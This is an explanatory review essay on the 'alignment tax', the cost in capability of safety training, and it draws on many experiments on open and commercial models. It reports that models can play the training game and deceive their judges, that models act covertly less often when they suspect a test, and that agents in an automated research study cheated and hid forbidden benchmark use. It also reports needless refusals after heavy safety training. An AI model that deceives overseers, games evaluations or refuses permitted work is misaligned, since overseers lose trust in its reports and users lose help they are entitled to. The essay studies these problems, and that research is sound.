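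The researchers would have preferred an assistant that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps talks the person out of it, which they called a "hostage negotiator". To train one, they planned to have workers choose the best reply instead of the worst, but in early trials some workers got confused when they had to provoke the model and then reward it for resisting. In the meantime, the researchers used a larger share of helpfulness requests during reinforcement learning. This partly solved the problem, though traces of the therapy advice remained in the later models.

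Some of the tax therefore came from a particular way of collecting data, and a better method might avoid it. OpenAI's researchers tried one in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). They trained the model based on whether its answers were safe, instead of teaching it to accept or refuse according to the request. The model can then give the harmless part of an answer and leave out the rest. When its answers were unsafe, the harms tended to be less severe than with refusal training. Human reviewers scored safety and ranked helpfulness separately, so a gain in one was less likely to hide a loss in the other.

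### Is a trade-off inevitable?

Better data can't remove every trade-off, according to an argument that has circulated on alignment forums since 2021. The argument describes these trade-offs as dials that can be turned to make an AI safer but less capable, or the reverse. Testing before release is one such dial, because the staff and computing it uses could have gone into the next model. Human review of an AI's plans is another, because an AI that waits for approval works more slowly and can't carry out plans that nobody understands. Other dials include how much money and internet access developers give an AI, and how strictly it should follow laws and customs.

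On this view, a certain amount of safety testing makes a product better, because the developers learn what is wrong with it, and only testing beyond that amount reduces capability.

Safety work can be a bonus overall even if the last and perhaps most important part of it is a tax, which reconciles much of the evidence for a bonus with the sceptics' view. Suppose the first month of testing improves a product by 5 points, the second improves it by 1, and the third sets it back 2 because it delays a better model. Together, the three months improve the product by 4 points, which is a negative tax. But a company interested only in the product would stop after two months, when it was 6 points ahead, even if the third month was the one most likely to reveal a dangerous fault.

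According to the forum argument, then, having a dial isn't reason enough to reject a safety method. Developers should ask how large a tax the safe setting imposes, and whether an AI at that setting could still do important work, such as research on making later systems safe. A low tax matters even if governments enforce the safe setting, because more people will comply with a 0.1% tax than with an 80% one. One reader replied that the dial with the lowest tax for developers isn't necessarily the best for society. A government may do better with a higher-tax dial whose setting outsiders can check.

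The size of the tax may also change as AI improves. People sometimes describe alignment as a problem that needs no more resources once it is solved, and sometimes as a permanent tax. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *safety tax functions* (2024) reconciles the two by letting the tax vary with the technology's capability. If t(c) is the share of resources that safety needs at capability c, a permanent tax might be, for example, 10% at every level, while a solvable problem might require 30% up to some level and zero beyond it. Many other curves are possible.

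The alignment tax could plausibly start low, because early AI systems have few ways to cause a catastrophe. It would peak when systems are somewhat more capable than people, then fall as researchers, with help from AI, learn how to build safe ones. If so, Anthropic's finding that small models had an alignment tax and large ones did not covers only a short period near the start, and the fall in the tax over that period is little reason to expect it to keep falling.

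### Training with and without safety data

Open models allow a cleaner test than most commercial ones, because researchers can change the safety data and leave the rest of the training alone. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta, on 20,000 general instructions, then repeated the training with between 100 and 2,000 safety examples added. To make these examples, they turned questions that people had used to provoke an Anthropic model into instructions and had GPT-3.5 write safe replies, most of which were refusals.

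| Safety examples added | BoolQ (yes/no questions) | PIQA (physical common sense) | OpenBookQA (science) | Wins against an older OpenAI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.2 | 79.7 | 34.8 | 30.2% |
| 500 | 77.1 | 79.5 | 34.8 | 34.2% |
| 2,000 | 77.1 | 79.3 | 34.6 | 33.0% |

The benchmark scores hardly changed, and the differences in wins were within the margin of error. Without safety examples, the model had given unsafe replies to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions the researchers checked. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples made its answers much less harmful. By these figures, safety improved considerably with almost no loss in performance.

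The loss in helpfulness appeared in a different test, which used 50 safe questions with alarming wording, such as how to kill weeds. The model trained with 2,000 safety examples, about 9% of its training data, was needlessly cautious on more than half of these questions. The benchmarks in the table did not show this because their questions are unlikely to trigger refusals. The model had become worse for ordinary users, as the sceptics would predict, but only with the larger amounts of safety data. A developer who stopped at a few hundred examples would have had most of the safety benefit with less needless caution.

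The safety was also rather narrow. Bianchi and colleagues found that a model trained on safety examples written as questions ("How do I break into a house?") obeyed malicious instructions more often than one trained on examples written as instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house"). They also expected skilled attackers to get past even the safer model. Training a model to refuse direct requests may therefore have a low alignment tax but give only fairly modest protection.

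*Tulu 3* (2024), the paper on the open training recipe behind one of the models in Lambert's comparison, reports a similar result. When its researchers removed the safety examples from supervised fine-tuning, the safety average changed and most other skills stayed roughly the same, whereas removing real user conversations slightly weakened most skills. The researchers called safety "orthogonal" to the other skills, meaning that they could change one without much affecting the other. This is evidence that the tax is small, but only for one stage of training and for the skills they measured.

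A developer can also make a model safer by removing training examples that weaken its safety. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) tests this with SafeTulu, a filtered version of the Tülu data. For Qwen 3 1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, one automated attack's success rate fell from 48% to 37% and another's fell from 43% to 36%. The model's score for following precise instructions rose from 37 to 46, but removing examples at random raised it to 45, so nearly all of this apparent alignment bonus had nothing to do with safety. The protection against attacks did come from choosing which examples to remove.

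These experiments suggest that a modest amount of safety data only slightly reduces a model's knowledge or reasoning. The models had at most 13 billion parameters, except perhaps the largest Tülu models, and the experiments mostly tested requests where refusal was an adequate safe response. The case for a substantial hidden tax is stronger where a useful model has to judge which requests to answer and how much help to give.

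### Can larger models be both helpful and harmless?

Anthropic's own reply to the sceptics was that the conflict shrinks as models grow. Its larger preference models did better on both kinds of data at once, and the proportions of the mixture mattered less to them. In a further experiment, the researchers trained on all the data but varied the importance of harmlessness:

total loss = helpfulness loss + λ × harmlessness loss.

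Raising λ from 1 to 10 makes each harmlessness error count ten times as much. This change made the smallest model, with 13 million parameters, 7.4% less accurate at judging helpfulness, but made the 52-billion-parameter model only 1.5% less accurate. The researchers suggested that a preference model first identifies the kind of request and then applies the appropriate standard. A larger model would be better at telling reasonable requests from harmful ones, so it would apply the wrong standard less often.

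The finished assistants support this reply. The researchers reported that the combined models were very helpful and much less harmful than the helpful-only ones. Crowdworkers preferred the best combined model's answers to those of hired professional writers about 57% of the time, although the researchers warned against reading too much into that. Whatever its effect on the preference models, the conflict did not make Anthropic's assistant useless. But a very helpful model could still be somewhat less helpful than one without harmlessness training, which is all the sceptics claim. Tanwar and Atanasova's experiments can't resolve this, because both model families they chose stop below 2 billion parameters.

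The conflict takes a different form when models act on a user's behalf. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, studied 144 simulated tasks in which a model uses tools such as medical records or a file system. Most of the requests were legitimate, so refusing was seldom right. Refusing to send firefighters to a fire, for example, could be the most dangerous choice. Another model scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and, separately, for helpfulness.

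In one task, a user asked Qwen 2.5 7B to increase a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, but did not give the new dose. The model guessed one and changed the record, scoring 3 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. After safety training, it asked what the new dose should be and scored 2 for helpfulness and 3 for safety.

Plaut trained four open models for safety alone, for helpfulness alone, for one and then the other, and for both at once. The models that gained more safety lost more helpfulness, and a linear fit explained 77% of the variation. Models trained for both at once fell on the same line. When helpfulness training followed safety training, 84% of the safety gain survived, but almost none of the helpfulness gain survived in the opposite order.

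The line looks like strong evidence of a tax, but it may reflect the training method. An agent could score well on both measures by looking up the missing facts before it acted. The training data included attempts that did so, but the four models did not learn to do it. Plaut used one training technique and one set of tasks, and had far fewer usable examples for training both aims together. None of the models was close to the state of the art.

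OpenAI's models did better on the same tasks. One judge scored GPT-4.1 at 2.60 for helpfulness and 1.77 for safety, and scored the later GPT-5.1 the same for helpfulness but 2.51 for safety. A version of Qwen 3 32B scored higher than either for helpfulness, at 2.81, but only 1.73 for safety (the judge was also a Qwen 3 32B model). A company can evidently make an agent much safer without making it less helpful than its predecessor. But GPT-5.1 was also more capable in general, so the hidden tax would be the extra helpfulness it might have gained without safety training. Measuring that would require a version of GPT-5.1 trained only to be helpful.

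## The view that these results do not measure the tax that matters

Another group of critics thinks the whole commercial record shows only the tax on making a model behave acceptably while people can still check its work. They worry about the tax on aligning a system whose work people can't reliably check, which the record doesn't measure. If OpenAI trained a helpful-only GPT-5.1 and found it no more helpful than the one on sale, the sceptics would have to concede that safety training hadn't made that model less helpful, but this second group would still have the same worry.

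The InstructGPT figures come mostly from work that people could check. Ouyang and colleagues generally told their contractors to skip evaluations they lacked the expertise to make. This was sensible, but it means that the 85% preference for InstructGPT is hardly evidence about answers the contractors couldn't judge.

### Three quantities under one name

One reader on an alignment forum answered the case for a negative tax by separating three quantities that people call the alignment tax. Two of them concern transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake the world, for instance by automating most scientific research:

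- The nearest gap is the difficulty of building the easiest safe transformative AI, minus the difficulty of building the easiest dangerous one.
- The expected gap is the expected difficulty of building transformative AI given that it turns out safe, minus the expected difficulty whether it turns out safe or dangerous.
- The average drag is how much, on average, effort spent on alignment takes away from an AI's usefulness.

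An invented example shows how the average drag can be negative while both gaps are positive. Suppose there are four routes to transformative AI.

| Route (invented figures) | Difficulty | Chance that developers take it |
|---|---|---|
| A, dangerous | 100 | 50% |
| B, dangerous | 120 | 20% |
| C, safe | 130 | 20% |
| D, safe | 160 | 10% |

The nearest gap is 130 − 100 = 30. The expected difficulty is 116 over all four routes and 140 over the safe routes alone, so the expected gap is 24.

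Suppose alignment researchers invent a method like RLHF that makes every AI more useful and every route 10 points easier. The average drag is negative, because the alignment work has made AIs more useful. But A now takes 90 points and C takes 120, so the nearest gap is still 30, and if the chances stay the same, the expected gap is still 24. If the method helped only on the dangerous routes, the nearest gap would grow to 40.

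The gaps shrink only if a method helps the safe routes more than the dangerous ones. If a method took 40 points off route C alone, route C would become the easiest of the four, and a developer who cared only about getting there first would choose it. Defenders of the negative tax accepted the reader's distinction and replied that they were hoping for this kind of method.

The evidence from InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistants covers only the average performance loss from alignment training, on certain models and tests. Yudkowsky's old estimate of how much longer a careful project takes is closer to the gap between aligned transformative AI and the nearest unaligned alternative. Nobody has measured that gap, because nobody has built either kind of system.

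### Why success with weak systems may not carry over

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky explains why he expects a large gap. RLHF relies on people marking down a model's mistakes, and InstructGPT could make thousands of them without doing much damage. Developers can't use this method on an AI if one mistake would kill the people doing the marking, so they have to train it while it is weak or confined and hope that its good behaviour lasts. Yudkowsky thinks most of the danger comes from having to get this right on the "first critical try".

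Some faults may also appear too late for developers to practise on them. For example, an AI can't behave well in order to deceive its developers until it understands that they are judging it. Yudkowsky guesses that this fault would appear about midway through the list of problems that a superintelligence would bring. If so, around half of the problems would first arise in systems that might already be deceiving their developers. Developers could train a weak model against a toy version of a takeover, but he expects the fix to fail in a much more intelligent system.

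Another difficulty is that human judges make systematic errors. Suppose they prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one 60% of the time. Under the formula for reward models, training will teach the model to score the wrong answer about 0.4 points higher. More comparisons from the same judges would make that estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the error. A 2023 survey of RLHF's flaws likewise separated open problems from fundamental limitations, and recommended several layers of protection and outside auditing.

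Yudkowsky thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future with all the simple methods that work. On his account, the tax is so high because nobody has that textbook, and researchers may not get enough attempts to write it.

He also rejects avoiding the tax by using AI only for harmless tasks. He points out that a sponge is safe, but building one doesn't stop a less careful developer from building something dangerous six months later.

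Much of this view depends on a sharp distinction between failures that people survive and failures that they don't. If AI becomes dangerous gradually, developers may be able to learn from serious but limited accidents. Yudkowsky concedes that researchers could deliberately produce some of the later problems early. That would help if they foresaw the right problems, reproduced them, and found solutions that still worked in stronger systems. His doubt that they will do all of this is a forecast rather than a finding.

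### Training that rewards the appearance of good behaviour

Ajeya Cotra argues in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) that a company could take ordinary safety seriously and still end up with a dangerous model. She imagines a company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex to do scientific research using a computer. Magma's training method is much like InstructGPT's, but the model is far more powerful and the tasks are far harder.

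When Magma's researchers notice bad behaviour, they take the obvious steps of changing the training data or the rewards, training Alex again and testing it on fresh examples. Cotra expects Alex to eventually pass every safety test they can devise. But she worries that it could pass because it has learned to do whatever earns reward, which she calls playing the training game.

Suppose Alex has 100 training tasks, each worth one point (the numbers are invented). On 98 of them, the judges like the honest answer best. On the other two, the judges are mistaken and give the honest answer no points. An honest model earns 98 points, and one that tells the judges what they want to hear earns 100. If Magma corrects one of the two mistakes, the honest model earns 99. If it corrects both, the two models tie at 100, and the training still gives Alex no reason to prefer honesty.

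Cotra's example of a mistaken judge is the Catholic Church in the 1400s. If the Church had trained Alex, and Alex had worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun, Alex would probably have received more reward for keeping quiet than for saying so.

She goes through the usual remedies and argues that each one changes what Alex has to learn but doesn't solve the problem. If Magma hires more thoughtful judges, Alex gains by learning to manipulate thoughtful people. If Magma sets traps, Alex gains by learning to recognise them. If Magma catches Alex trying to take control and punishes it, Alex may learn to wait until an attempt would succeed.

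These remedies are roughly what a company needs to sell a model. They should prevent most prejudiced remarks, encouragement of self-harm and accidental deletion of a customer's code. Magma would find that its safety work had earned back its cost, and it would have no commercial reason to look for a danger that customers never see. A more capable Alex would pass the tests more easily, so the measured tax could fall while the danger grew.

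Cotra also explains why the matter is hard to settle from the commercial record. Suppose that over several years researchers train out one bad behaviour after another until they find no more. Optimists and pessimists would both expect this result, optimists because they think the models would learn to behave well and pessimists because they think the models would learn which behaviours the tests detect.

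Cotra did not think Magma's story was the most likely way for AI to develop, and she assumed, without predicting it, that companies would race ahead with only basic precautions. She also did not think takeover was especially hard to avoid if people worked on it. Some researchers told her that honesty might be simpler for a network to learn than calculated deception, so training might favour honesty even when deception earned slightly more reward. Cotra was unconvinced, but her example of 100 invented tasks can't rule this out, because it shows which behaviour the rewards favour, and a real network may learn something else.

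### The case for learning from systems already in use

One of the researchers who started OpenAI's work on RLHF in 2017 has defended it against critics. He agreed that simple human feedback might fail on advanced systems, because people will struggle to judge the consequences of an AI's actions and an AI could turn on them too quickly for anyone to respond. But he regarded RLHF as a first step toward more ambitious proposals, such as having two AIs debate in front of a human judge, which also train a model on expensive human evaluations. He argued that researchers can't build those until the basic version works, and that few people will fund fixes for RLHF's hypothetical failures before anyone has tried it.

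He also thought the pessimists were overconfident. Most of their arguments apply to systems beyond human ability, but how far beyond is unclear. If the problems start late enough, moderately superhuman AI could help solve them. He thought experiments were needed to find out whether a model would learn to deceive its developers despite simple countermeasures. The existing arguments could make such deception plausible but could not justify 90% confidence rather than 50%.

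His critics replied that making models more useful attracts money, which also speeds up dangerous AI. One of them estimated that ChatGPT alone did as much for AI development as $10 billion of extra investment, and attributed most of its success to RLHF. The researcher answered that people had underestimated language models and would soon have found this out anyway, and that training on good sample conversations would have worked nearly as well. He guessed that his own work had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. If his critic was closer to the truth, then in the example of the four routes, the alignment bonus partly subsidized route A.

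Ouyang and colleagues had made a similar case for working on models that people already use, arguing that such work quickly shows what succeeds and what fails, and makes alignment researchers keep up with the rest of the field. They pointed to an earlier project in which OpenAI used RLHF to summarize whole books, a task that people find hard to judge directly. But they conceded that they were "not directly facing alignment problems that occur only when aligning superhuman systems". The InstructGPT researchers and their critics therefore agreed about what the experiment left out, but disagreed about whether the practice would help when the harder problems arrived.

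### Training a model not to act covertly

Training against the behaviour that the critics fear would provide better evidence. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published such an experiment in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about written principles against covert action before acting. Covert action here means deliberately hiding or distorting information that matters to the task, such as lying about what the model has done.

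The researchers then tested the models in more than 180 situations unlike those in the training. The rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The training also largely stopped a model from pursuing a hidden goal that the researchers had given it beforehand, although further probing still revealed misbehaviour.

This test is much closer to Cotra's worry than a test of politeness is, but it has the difficulty she described. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. When the researchers varied this awareness, the models acted covertly less often when they were aware of a test than when they were not.

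Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose a trained model acts covertly 0.1% of the time when it suspects a test and 3% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in nine cases out of ten, the measured rate is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 3% = 0.39%,

which is almost exactly what the researchers measured for o3. In real use, if the model never suspected a test, the rate would be nearly eight times higher. Even 3% would be a large improvement on 13%, so awareness of testing need not make the whole gain an illusion. It does mean that the 0.4% can't be taken as the rate that a customer would see.

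Estimating the tax also requires knowing how much ability the models lost, and the study's abstract gives no figure for that. Even a method with a low tax is worthwhile only if it reduces hidden deception as well as visible deception.

### Did the automated researchers' fixes cost anything?

In August 2026 Anthropic released a study that seems to be strong evidence for a very small tax. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents do alignment research. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a way of training a small open model, trained it for about 30 minutes on a single chip, looked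 at the scores and tried again.

On each test, an agent's score was the share of the possible improvement it achieved. Raising a model from 40 to 70 out of 100 on a safety test, for example, earned a score of one half. The overall score was the geometric mean of the scores on three to five tests. Because a geometric mean multiplies the scores together, a method that made no progress on one test scored zero overall.

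The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a test that the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while human researchers closed 20%. The comparison favours the agents, because their figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. The 28 human researchers had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

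In the study, an agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, and Anthropic paid its human researchers $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, not counting the chips or the other AI systems that supervised the work. That is about as much as six hours of a researcher's time. The development tax may therefore be falling quickly for faults that a benchmark can detect.

The performance tax is harder to interpret because the check for it can miss a real loss. Every trained model took tests of general knowledge, school mathematics and following precise instructions. A method failed if the model's 95% confidence interval on any of these lay entirely below the original model's. If the original model scored 60, give or take 3, and the trained one scored 55, give or take 3, the intervals would be 57 to 63 and 52 to 58. These overlap, so the method would pass despite a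 tax of 5 points. A pass therefore means only that any loss was too small for this check to catch.

Anthropic's descriptions differ on whether the fixes reduced capability. Its summary says that the fixes came "without degrading capabilities". The first posted version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, says in places that the chosen methods preserved general capability, while the later version says that they "largely" preserved it. The check supports the later wording. None of the three tests was designed to detect needless refusals, which are the harm that Bianchi and colleagues found from adding too much safety data.

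Some of the agents' proposals and some of the human ones failed the capability check. Human researchers offered ideas for seven of the ten faults, and for three of those, no human idea both passed the check and improved every safety test. Low-tax fixes existed for these small models, but people did not easily find them at the first attempt.

Chen and colleagues chose to study faults that have public benchmarks, partly because success on them can be measured. They contrast these faults with the problems of supervising work that people can't judge and getting a model to reveal what it knows. They cite a warning that using automated researchers on such problems could be dangerous, because people might miss mistakes. Their own agents sometimes cheated even though the rules were clear. In 2.4% of 1,601 recorded runs, monitoring caught and excluded behaviour such as resubmitting an unchanged method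 in the hope of a better score by chance, or concealing a forbidden use of benchmark data.

The study also included a small test of a more realistic case. Claude Sonnet 5, acting as the researcher, trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and brought it close to the released model's alignment scores with only about 2,400 examples. The researchers limit this result to the ten faults they measured. It suggests that the visible part of alignment could come to take very few resources, as Cotra expected, though she also expected that the scores would not measure the dangerous part.

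### Evidence that would carry over

People may one day have to supervise an AI that knows more than they do, and researchers can simulate that situation in advance. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents study how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The weaker model stands in for the human supervisors. In a test of this kind, the experimenters can withhold the correct answers and use them to check the result.

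Such a test could put a price on poor supervision:

tax = score when trained on correct answers − score when trained on the weak supervisor's answers.

If the strong model scored 90 after training on correct answers and 75 after training on the weak supervisor's answers (invented numbers), the tax would be 15 points. Measuring how the tax changes as the capability gap between the strong model and its supervisor grows would be more informative about future systems than another comparison of chatbots. These measurements would still not cover deliberate deception unless the strong model had some reason to mislead its supervisor.

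To cover deception, researchers can plant a hidden goal in a model and ask a separate team, which isn't told the goal, to remove it. The team would have to succeed on models that detect they might be under test, and keep succeeding as models become more capable. OpenAI and Apollo Research have made some progress toward such a test.

Ruling out rare failures takes many trials. If a model behaves well in 3,000 independent trials, a researcher can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 0.1%. Being equally confident that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. These trials are weak evidence about real work if the model can distinguish the two, so researchers would also need to show that it can't, or read its internal processing well enough that they don't have to rely on its behaviour alone.

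Each of these experiments would also have to report the change in ability, with its margin of error, and the computing and staff time used, including what was spent on methods that failed along the way. Reporting only "no significant loss" would not be enough, because a company deciding whether to use a method on its most valuable model needs to know how much it is giving up.

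## Does safety training reduce what a model can do?

Researchers have measured the loss of ability mainly on small, downloadable models, and their results range from no detectable loss to about 30 percentage points. The results vary partly because not all of the researchers were studying safety training. Some trained a model to refuse harmful requests, while others trained it to prefer one kind of answer for reasons unrelated to safety, and both groups call the loss an alignment tax. The results also vary because a model can score lower on a test without losing the ability the test is meant to measure.

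### How a model loses an ability, or only seems to

A model stores all its skills in the same weights, so training that changes them to improve refusals may make it worse at translation. If the training data contain no translation, nothing corrects the damage. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and OpenAI designed PPO-ptx to counter it.

Training can also make a model repeat one answer where it used to produce several. Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and training them on short examples may teach them to end it too soon.

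Some apparent losses in capability come from the scoring. In one test in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, a model with 4 billion parameters had to copy details, including the section number, from text written like a company filing. Partway through training, it began to write "1" where the answer key had "Item 1". It scored 61.6% on average when the grading program accepted only exact matches, and 98.8% when the program treated the two forms as the same.

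Shorter answers can have a similar effect. Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, trained Qwen3.8-27B on 519 examples of short, plain Korean. The typical answer shrank from at least 1,329 characters to 152. When users asked about investments, the trained model also gave standard warnings, such as the risk of losing money, about 22 points less often. When Han made the original and trained models write answers of equal length, the gap fell to 3–5 points at 400 characters or more and disappeared at 200 or fewer. The original model also dropped warnings when it had to be brief, so most of the loss came from the answers being shorter. The figures are rough, because two automatic detectors often disagreed about whether an answer contained a warning, and Han could not confirm afterwards which model had produced which answers.

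A customer who needs the warning is worse off without it, even though the model can still give it. When Han trained the model specifically to include warnings in a later stage, it gave them much more often than the original did at every length.

The wording of a prompt can also hide an ability that a model still has. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, whose work Han draws on, argue that further training often makes a model infer the wrong task from a prompt, even though it retains the knowledge needed for the right one. If so, a clearer prompt should restore the score, and researchers who don't try one can't distinguish a hidden ability from a lost one.

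### What RLHF did to earlier models

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, tracked how much ability a model lost as training went on. Their baseline was OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, which they had trained to follow instructions using ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. They then ran a simple form of RLHF on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The model wrote several answers to each request, a reward model scored them, and the model trained on the best one.

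As the reward rose, scores for French-to-English translation and reading comprehension kept falling. Scores on common-sense questions rose at first, then fell. A developer who stopped this run early would have measured an alignment tax on translation but an improvement on common-sense questions.

The researchers compared several ways to limit the damage, including stopping early, penalising changes to the model's weights (its parameters), and making the trained model imitate its old outputs. Each of these protected some ability but gave up some reward. Nearly always, the best trade-off came from averaging the weights from before and after RLHF:

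averaged weight = (1 − α) × weight before + α × weight after.

If a weight was 0.20 before RLHF and 0.30 after it, for example, an α of 0.6 gives 0.26. Developers can try many values of α without retraining the model.

Lin and colleagues suggest that averaging the two networks works because they rely on partly different features of the text, and the average can use both sets. The benefit was clearest in the network's lower layers, which handle basic features such as the meanings of words. Averaging those layers raised both the reward and the test scores. The researchers therefore developed a method that uses a different α for each part of the network, and also tested it on Mistral-7B, a larger open model.

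Averaging also did better than mixing in old training text on two of three benchmarks, even when there was four times as much old text as RLHF data. That was still only about 0.01% of the model's original training data, so it probably missed many of the skills it was meant to preserve. OpenAI had more success with the same idea in PPO-ptx, on a much larger model and with a different algorithm.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is a rare case of a laboratory publishing a large commercial model's scores from both before and after post-training. On the multiple-choice parts of a set of professional and school exams, the base model averaged 73.7% and the model after RLHF averaged 74.0%, so by this measure there was no alignment tax. OpenAI left out the questions that required written answers because the base model struggled to follow instructions, which would have made the comparison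 unfair.

Calibration, however, got worse. On part of a large test of general knowledge, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy grew from 0.7 percentage points in the base model to 7.4 after post-training. Exam scores don't show this loss, because they count only right answers. But a law firm that has people check only the answers the model is unsure of would do a worse job of picking which answers to check.

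Both results are evidence about preference training in general and do not isolate the effect of safety training. Anthropic's preference data covered both helpfulness and harmlessness, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 for both.

### Safety training on reasoning models

Safety training can seriously reduce a model's abilities when it is the only training the model gets. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, a reasoning model made from an ordinary 32-billion-parameter Qwen assistant, on 1,000 harmful questions with safe answers, repeated five times. They used two datasets. In DirectRefusal, every example contained the same kind of brief thought followed by a refusal. The other dataset came from SafeChain, a collection in which the model reasons at length before it responds.

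They tested each version on AIME 2024 (a mathematics competition), GPQA (doctoral-level science) and MATH-500 (assorted mathematics problems). They also asked each version 1,000 harmful questions and counted the harmful answers.

| Version | AIME | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4% |
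| Reasoning, then SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8% |
| Reasoning, then DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal made the model very safe but lowered its average reasoning score by 30.9 points, more than the 22.6 points that reasoning training had added. After about ten minutes of safety training on eight chips, the model reasoned worse than the assistant it was built from, likely because it had seen thousands of examples in which brief reasoning was enough.

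SafeChain lowered the average by 7.1 points and removed about half of the harmful answers. AIME has only 30 questions, so the fall from 40% to 30% amounts to three questions.

One of the two other models that Huang and colleagues tried doesn't fit the trade-off they describe between reasoning and safety. LIMO-32B lost 8.1 points on GPQA after training on SafeChain, and its share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. The other model, from DeepSeek, lost only 1 point, or two questions, while its share of harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. The researchers suspect that it lost less because SafeChain's text came from a DeepSeek model and so resembled its own output. If they are right, much of the alignment tax came from unfamiliar text rather than from safety itself.

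Huang and colleagues' method is also harsher than commercial practice. They acknowledge that the last stage of DeepSeek's R1 training aimed to improve helpfulness, harmlessness and reasoning together. The SafeChain paper had reported that its data improved reasoning on some benchmarks. The experiment shows that careless safety training can ruin a reasoning model, but careful developers may avoid this.

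Some later papers define the tax in a way that assumes it always exists. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as the phenomenon that safety training "will inevitably sacrifice model general performance". The definition in *SAVeR²* (2026) allows the tax to be zero. It compares a model's reasoning score before and after safety training, and counts a fall as the tax and a rise as zero. This hides any gains. If one model loses 2 points and another gains 2, the average tax under this definition is 1 point, even though their average score is unchanged.

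Researchers have proposed many ways to reduce the loss in reasoning models. *SAVeR²* first teaches the model to reason about safety, then trains it on moderately difficult examples, with rewards for results that a program can check. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes other methods that filter the safety data or freeze the parameters that matter most for reasoning. It also cites a study in which shorter reasoning examples gave a better balance of safety and reasoning, so DirectRefusal may have faults other than brevity.

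### Safety training that does less damage

Sun and colleagues tried to prevent forgetting directly. At each step of ordinary training, a program calculates a gradient, which gives the direction of change that would improve the model fastest. Sun and colleagues calculate a gradient for safety, along with gradients for helpfulness and truthfulness from as few as 100 to 200 examples of each. They then remove the part of the safety gradient that would affect the other two:

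new step = g − U(Uᵀg).

Here g is the safety gradient, and the columns of U are perpendicular unit-length directions that cover the skills to protect. For example, if a model has only two weights, g is (3, 4), and a protected skill depends only on the first weight, the method changes the step to (0, 4). To a first approximation, this leaves the skill unchanged, but the step now improves safety by 4² = 16 units instead of 3² + 4² = 25. The approximation holds only for small changes, so the program recalculates the protected directions every few steps.

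The researchers tested the method on the instruction-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The safety training used 10,000 examples, first for supervised fine-tuning and then for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. The last column below averages the six tests that the researchers count as general ability.

| Model | Response to harmful requests (StrongREJECT, higher is safer) | General knowledge (MMLU) | Precise instructions (IFEval) | Six general tests |
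|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 56.6 | 71.1 | 67.3 | 49.3 |
| Llama, ordinary safety training | 99.9 | 69.0 | 43.3 | 43.1 |
| Llama, with protected skills | 94.5 | 70.0 | 57.7 | 47.9 |
| Qwen, original | 44.8 | 73.5 | 64.3 | 56.9 |
| Qwen, ordinary safety training | 95.5 | 72.1 | 51.9 | 51.8 |
| Qwen, with protected skills | 97.1 | 70.6 | 64.0 | 55.0 |

Ordinary safety training lowered general knowledge scores by only 1–2 points, but it lowered scores for following precise instructions by 24 points in Llama and 12 in Qwen. A company that published only the knowledge score could have reported almost no loss. Protecting the skills reduced the average loss from 6.3 to 1.4 points for Llama and from 5.1 to 1.9 for Qwen, although Qwen's knowledge score fell a little further.

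The researchers' summary figure gives a different picture of the method. For Qwen, it rose from 34.0% under ordinary safety training to 42.7% with the method. The figure matches the average percentage change over all ten tests, four of which measure safety. Under ordinary safety training, one safety test rose from 16 to 65.8, and that 311% increase accounted for 31 of the 34 points. Most of the further rise came from a test of short factual questions, on which the model went from 0.5% correct to 3.0%. Sun and colleagues advise readers to look at the separate scores.

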